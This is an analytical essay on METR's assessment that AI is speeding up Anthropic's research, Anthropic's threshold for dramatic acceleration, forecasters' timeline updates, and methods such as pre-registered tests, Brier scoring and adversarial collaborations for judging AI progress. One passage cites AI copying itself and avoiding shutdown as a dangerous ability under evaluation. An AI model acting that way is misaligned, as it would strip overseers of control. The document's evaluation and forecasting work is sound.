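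The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more towards benchmarks, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better one.

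Forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump also fits quite well. The jump comes with the first Mythos model, and afterwards scores rise about 1.6 times as fast as before. The difference matters because a jump may never happen again, while a steeper trend might continue. Even if there was a jump, most of the acceleration remains. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could have argued for a jump with no acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

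It's harder to say what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain it. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Some of Anthropic's researchers put more weight on those other factors. By dprkay's count, 2 of the 11 researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest, and another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

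METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore check some of the case for a faster pace, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement for the 80%.

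### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has a rule that depends on the answer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
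2. AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Anthropic had been close to a twofold speed-up from AI for months. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up as large but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version, considered that more likely too high than too low, and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that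 catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A factor of 1.97 is no less worrying than a factor of 2, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. The choice of baseline matters more. Anthropic's condition uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the last year with the average over the 19 months before it. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up when reasoning models arrived, partway through those 19 months. If Anthropic's progress followed the same pattern, its fastest earlier rate was above the average, and the factor to compare with the threshold is somewhat below 1.9. I think Anthropic is probably near the threshold, but we can't tell from the public data which side it is on.

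### From a doubled pace to tenfold researcher speed

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of 2. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a company get more from the same compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the pace and about AI's share of it.
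2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of this, the figure may be about 10.

Cotra means it is as if everyone at Anthropic did everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking. That is a bigger speedup than giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, since ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one.

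If better methods supplied half of past progress and training compute the other half, methods would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total, assuming compute's contribution stays the same. If methods supplied two thirds, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

The second step uses what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. In this case, research speed is labour to the power a, multiplied by experiment compute to the power 1 − a. Cotra sets a at 0.5. If methods have to improve g times as fast and compute doesn't help, the necessary labour is g^(1/a). The result is very sensitive to both numbers. This table counts only the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, assumes that methods supplied half of past progress, and leaves out the third step:

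| Overall pace relative to the past | Pace with only AI's share of the acceleration | Speed-up in methods | Labour needed if a = 0.7 | Labour needed if a = 0.5 | Labour needed if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 times | 6 times | 20 times |
| 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 8 times | 18 times | 120 times |

With METR's central estimate and Cotra's value of a, the researchers would be about 6 times as fast, and 10 times is a reasonable guess after adding the third step. But the plausible range is very wide. If other companies are included, the pace is 1.4, and researchers may be only 2 or 3 times as fast. A factor of 120 is hard to believe, which is some evidence against assuming both such a fast pace and such a small role for labour.

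The calculation also assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experiment compute is a likely driver of the acceleration, since METR's finding was about training compute. If Anthropic now had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend predicts, the 6 in the middle of the table would fall to 3.

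Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say they work about 12 times as fast with AI. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) doubted the answers to the survey of technical workers, in which the median respondent claimed to be 3 times as fast. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

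The amount of code engineers produce also suggests a gain in productivity, but doesn't show how large it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree.

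Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered the same kind of speed-up as Cotra and called a factor of 4 very unlikely at that time. That doesn't contradict a much higher figure in the autumn. The AI Futures Project has considered the possibility that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. By the arithmetic in the table, this would require researchers to work about twice as fast, compared with 6 times as fast for the autumn figure. If both figures are right, the researchers' speed-up tripled in about six months.

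### How forecasters reacted

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it 5 months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This was a large surprise to the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

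The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

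Several methods gave them similar dates. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the end of 2027, and so did extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated. Extending staff members' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, or later if they also assumed that AI's speed-up in May was only 1.2 times. The agreement offers limited reassurance because most of these methods rely on data from one company, and a mistake in its index or its staff's reports would affect several of them at once.

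A result to which a model assigned less than a 4% chance is evidence against the model, but it is also a reason to doubt the result. Suppose METR would arrive at a figure this high 60% of the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Someone who started with a 4% probability that the speed-up was at least 1.7 should then raise it to only 20%, because 0.04 × 0.6 is a fifth of (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1). Someone who already distrusted the model should end up with a much higher probability. Lifland and colleagues look for mistakes in their model but reach no firm conclusions, and they note that METR wouldn't be surprised by a pace as low as 1.3.

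Mowshowitz found the assessment unsurprising and made only minor changes. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and people inside the companies had long said that timelines were short. But according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast was clearly too low if METR's central estimate is right, but if the figure that includes other companies' models is closer to the truth, AI's share is about 1.3, at the top of his range.

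Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, separates two conclusions that people tend to conflate. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. An explosion needs a strong feedback loop in which better models supply much more research labour, that labour produces more research even if computing power stays limited, and the research produces better models.

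Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and he changed his view of the second less. Some economists had argued that extra labour would hardly help without extra computing, and he thinks a doubling of the pace rules this out. A shortage of computing could still slow research later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the argument. His inference from the doubled pace depends on the point that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic's experiment compute also grew faster than before, the doubling doesn't show that extra labour alone can speed up research that much.

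Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became uncomfortable with how much people were concluding from them. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that an AI superhuman at AI research would quickly surpass experts in everything else, because it might need data that is slow to collect, such as experience of running a business. METR's assessment contains no evidence about whether an AI would make that jump quickly.

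Suppose the assessment raises two people's probability of automated AI research by 2028 from 30% to 60%. One sees an 80% chance that superintelligence would soon follow, so their probability of both rises from 24% to 48%. The other sees a 20% chance, so theirs rises only from 6% to 12%. Both responded equally strongly to the same evidence, but the second person still has fairly long timelines. To shorten them, that person would need evidence about the step from automated research to superintelligence, such as fast improvement on work that companies can't easily train for.

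### When a weight protects a belief

It's reasonable to give an observation little weight if your view predicted it, but the opposite observation then has to count against your view. The numbers of the 70% believer in the earlier example imply a 45% chance that judgement clearly improves. If it does, their confidence rises to 93%, so it must fall to 51% if it doesn't. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 70%, so someone who expects the year's evidence to make them more confident on average has made a mistake.

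People with short timelines tend to count fast progress as confirmation and slow progress as a brief delay. Greenblatt did not do this after GPT-5, when he cut his estimate for 2029 even though progress had been faster than the historical rate. People with long timelines tend to name an ability that would impress them and then reclassify it as easy once a model has it. Sometimes they are right, as with chess, which turned out to need much less general intelligence than many people had thought. But their argument for reclassifying an ability should be one they would have accepted before they knew the result.

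People can also be too quick to say that they saw something coming. Mowshowitz's small update is easy to defend because the expectation of faster research was on record beforehand. Someone who had never mentioned a speed-up before November has less reason to call it unsurprising, as does a sceptic who says only afterwards that AI would obviously speed up research at an AI company.

People sometimes treat the need to prepare for an outcome as evidence that it is likely. A government may be right to prepare for transformative AI within two years even if the probability is only 10%, because being unprepared would do so much harm. Officials who raise their estimate to justify the preparations will misread later developments.

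Readers can interpret the redactions in METR's assessment in different ways. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. A sceptic could just as easily suppose that the hidden factors explain the acceleration without AI. But METR's staff took the hidden evidence into account when they guessed 80%, so anyone who accepts that guess and then adjusts it in either direction because of the redactions is counting the same evidence twice.

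## How can observers who disagree judge progress together?

People who interpret a result only after seeing it can usually fit it to what they already believed. Observers who disagree can avoid much of this by settling, before anyone tests a new model, what they will measure and what each result would mean to them:

1. Each observer names a decision or forecast that the model could affect. Otherwise they can't say which abilities matter.
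2. They list the abilities it depends on. If they wait for the results, the list will tend to contain whatever the model turned out to be good at, or bad at.
3. They fix the tests, harness, budget and number of runs. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses, so whoever picks the harness afterwards can often pick the winner.
4. Each observer writes down a probability for every result. Someone who gave a result 10% can't later claim to have seen it coming.
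5. They score the probabilities once the results are in.
6. They publish a capability profile with margins of error, and each adds their own conclusion. They don't need a joint verdict on whether the model is "better".

### Two observers of the same model

Imagine that a retailer's manager wants to know whether an agent may issue refunds without a person checking them, and a forecaster wants to know whether AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. They agree on four tests and get these results:

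| Measurement | Old model | New model | 95% interval for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on 1,000 past refund requests | 6% | 1% | 0.5–1.8% |
| Share of 300 attempts to trick it that succeed | 4% | 0% | 0–1.2% |
| Chip time an expert needs, divided by the model's | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1–4.4 |
| Agreement with experts on 200 pairs of research proposals | 57% | 60% | 53–67% |

Checking a request costs the retailer $1, and a wrong decision costs it $50 on average, so checks are worth paying for only if more than 2% of decisions are wrong. The whole interval for the new model's error rate is below 2%, so the manager can stop checking ordinary refunds. It would be sensible to have a person check the largest ones, because a trick that works 1% of the time could go unnoticed in 300 attempts, and customers who find one will use it again.

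The forecaster started with a 30% probability that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. The refund results are about equally likely whether or not that happens, so they change nothing. Before the test, the forecaster had put the chance that the model would be at least twice as efficient as the expert at 0.8 if AI research will be automated by then and 0.5 if not. For agreement below 65% on the proposals, the numbers were 0.4 and 0.7. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 7 by 0.8/0.5 and by 0.4/0.7 gives about 2.7 to 7, or 28%. (This treats the two results as independent evidence.)

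So the new model changes the retailer's work this month but barely changes the forecast. The manager and the forecaster accept every number in the table, and neither has made a mistake. If the model had instead got 4% of refunds wrong but agreed with the experts on 75% of the proposals, the manager would have kept the checks and the forecaster would have raised the forecast to 58%.

### Scoring the forecasts

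A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. (The Princeton study of reliability subtracted it from 1, so that higher was better.) These are the probabilities that the two observers wrote down in advance:

| Event | Happened? | Manager | Score | Forecaster | Score |
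|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% of refund decisions wrong | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.09 |
| No successful trick | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.16 |
| At least twice as efficient as the expert | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| At least 65% agreement on proposals | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | | 0.14 |

The forecaster did better, and the manager did slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by always answering 50%. Exaggerating worsens the expected score under this rule. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70%, and 0.30 by writing 100%.

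Four questions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, though. Suppose each of ten independent events has an 80% chance of happening. Nearly a third of the time, someone who says 80% for every event will score no better than someone who says 60%. With 50 events, that falls to about 6% of the time. Questions about a single model aren't independent either, because a surprisingly good model will beat the forecasts on many of them at once. A fair comparison needs many questions spread over several models.

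### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design and carry out a study together. The best-documented one on AI took place in the spring of 2023 and concerned the risk from AI, not the pace of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find them.

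Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments made during the project weren't what had changed their forecasts.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects weren't strong cruxes, so even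 complete agreement about benchmarks would have done little to settle this argument.

The cruxes were so weak for a mathematical reason. If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks some event is 20% likely, the event can't raise their estimate above 0.6%, because 20% of 0.6% already accounts for the whole 0.12%. For an event to raise the estimate to 12%, the sceptic would have to consider it at most 1% likely. So events that the sceptics half expected could never have brought them close to the worried group, and their small movement isn't proof of stubbornness. The institute suggests also looking for unlikely events that would greatly change people's minds.

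The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

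Their views were much closer on a longer timescale. The worried group's median probability of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong.

Small changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held, which may be more useful than a compromise.

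### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), doesn't ask its members to persuade each other. It regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and sometimes repeats a question. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, it asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a 10-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average answers:

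| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact by 2040 roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. This disagreement was probably easier to reduce than the one about catastrophe, because nine months of fast progress is fairly direct evidence about that impact. Both groups could still be wrong, though. The gap between experts and the public grew slightly, perhaps because the public followed the news less closely.

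Respondents to the same survey forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all, while AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which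 earned a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible.

Most forecasters were more accurate about the economy. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. So forecasters don't underestimate everything about AI.

### Common ground between two opposed camps

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*. The statement appeared in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought them together and wrote the first draft. It grew out of a workshop where three of the six spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

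All of them thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that agents might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on several policies, including independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

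They still disagreed mainly about what a saturated benchmark implies. Both sides accepted a gap between test scores and usefulness at work, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was much larger. They also thought that AI could become strong AGI only through slow feedback from real-world use, while the other side expected automated research to get there quickly. The statement didn't reduce these disagreements, but it showed that benchmark scores over the next few years would do little to resolve them, because both sides expected the same scores.

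A year later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues thought that strong AGI could easily arrive before 2028, so part of the common ground was gone. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view as much, the two camps now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025, and by 2028 they will be able to check both views against what happened.

### Grading *AI 2027*

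*AI 2027* contained many dated predictions, so its forecasters could later estimate how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with the predicted 85%.

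That miss is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. If the benchmark's faulty tests capped honest scores at around 84%, the forecast was very unlikely to come true however good the models were.

The 65% also depends on how the forecasters combined the grades. They averaged over categories of prediction because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the change could come from grading a different list.

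These forecasters graded their own work, although they reported their misses openly. For example, they had expected China to consolidate its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. An outsider now runs the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction a status from "confirmed" to "not yet testable", lists the evidence on both sides and describes what would change the status.

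Even if all the scenario's predictions had come true so far, that would be only moderate evidence for its dramatic ending, because its opponents expected similar benchmark results. The predictions about AI speeding up AI research are more informative, because the two sides disagree about where that speedup leads. The speedup was behind the scenario's prediction in February and, if METR's estimate is right, ahead of it by November.

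### One observer's list

A single person can do a modest version of this. In March 2026, Kirgis published the questions he uses to follow AI progress. He asks whether models can identify gaps in their knowledge, whether they can make up for weaknesses such as poor perception, whether they can keep working in open-ended settings at a reasonable cost, and whether they can be used to improve AI.

For the last question, he cites a test in which frontier models had ten hours and one chip to train small language models. The best one raised the small models' average benchmark score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies that made the small models had reached 51.1% with far more resources. His evidence on the other side includes a game of tic-tac-toe that Claude Opus 4.6 lost after working out how to play it with someone on an online whiteboard.

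The list shows which evidence has changed his mind since the summer of 2025, when he thought it reasonable to believe that progress had partly stalled. But he gave no probabilities, so nobody can score him. He could fix this by adding a forecast, such as a 60% chance that a model will reach 51.1% on the same test by March 2027.

### Worn-out tests, disputed wording and hidden evidence

A test that observers agree on may stop being useful before they settle their disagreement. The best score on MMLU rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting it (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Replacements are getting expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to do it. Observers who want to compare models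 over several years should choose the next test before the current one saturates, and run some of the same models on both.

Wording causes problems even among people who cooperate. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration couldn't tell whether a milestone required an AI that can break into secured computing clusters or something much easier. The institute also had to correct an error in its first LEAP report, *Introducing LEAP*, involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement. Cotra and Anthropic disagree about whether the company has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

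People could now easily dispute whether one milestone in the joint statement of November 2025 has been met. All the signatories expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. AI has since proved hundreds of new mathematical results, but someone could object that mathematics isn't science, or that the models weren't independent because people chose the problems. Both objections are reasonable, so the signatories would have needed to settle them in 2025. It helps to write down a few borderline cases with each milestone and name someone to decide the rest.

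Hidden evidence is harder to deal with, because careful wording can't reveal what a company keeps secret. When Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment, METR kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Observers on both sides could go further by agreeing on a reviewer and a few exact questions before the reviewer sees the data. They could also write down in advance how much each answer would change their minds. They would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would decide how much before hearing the answers.
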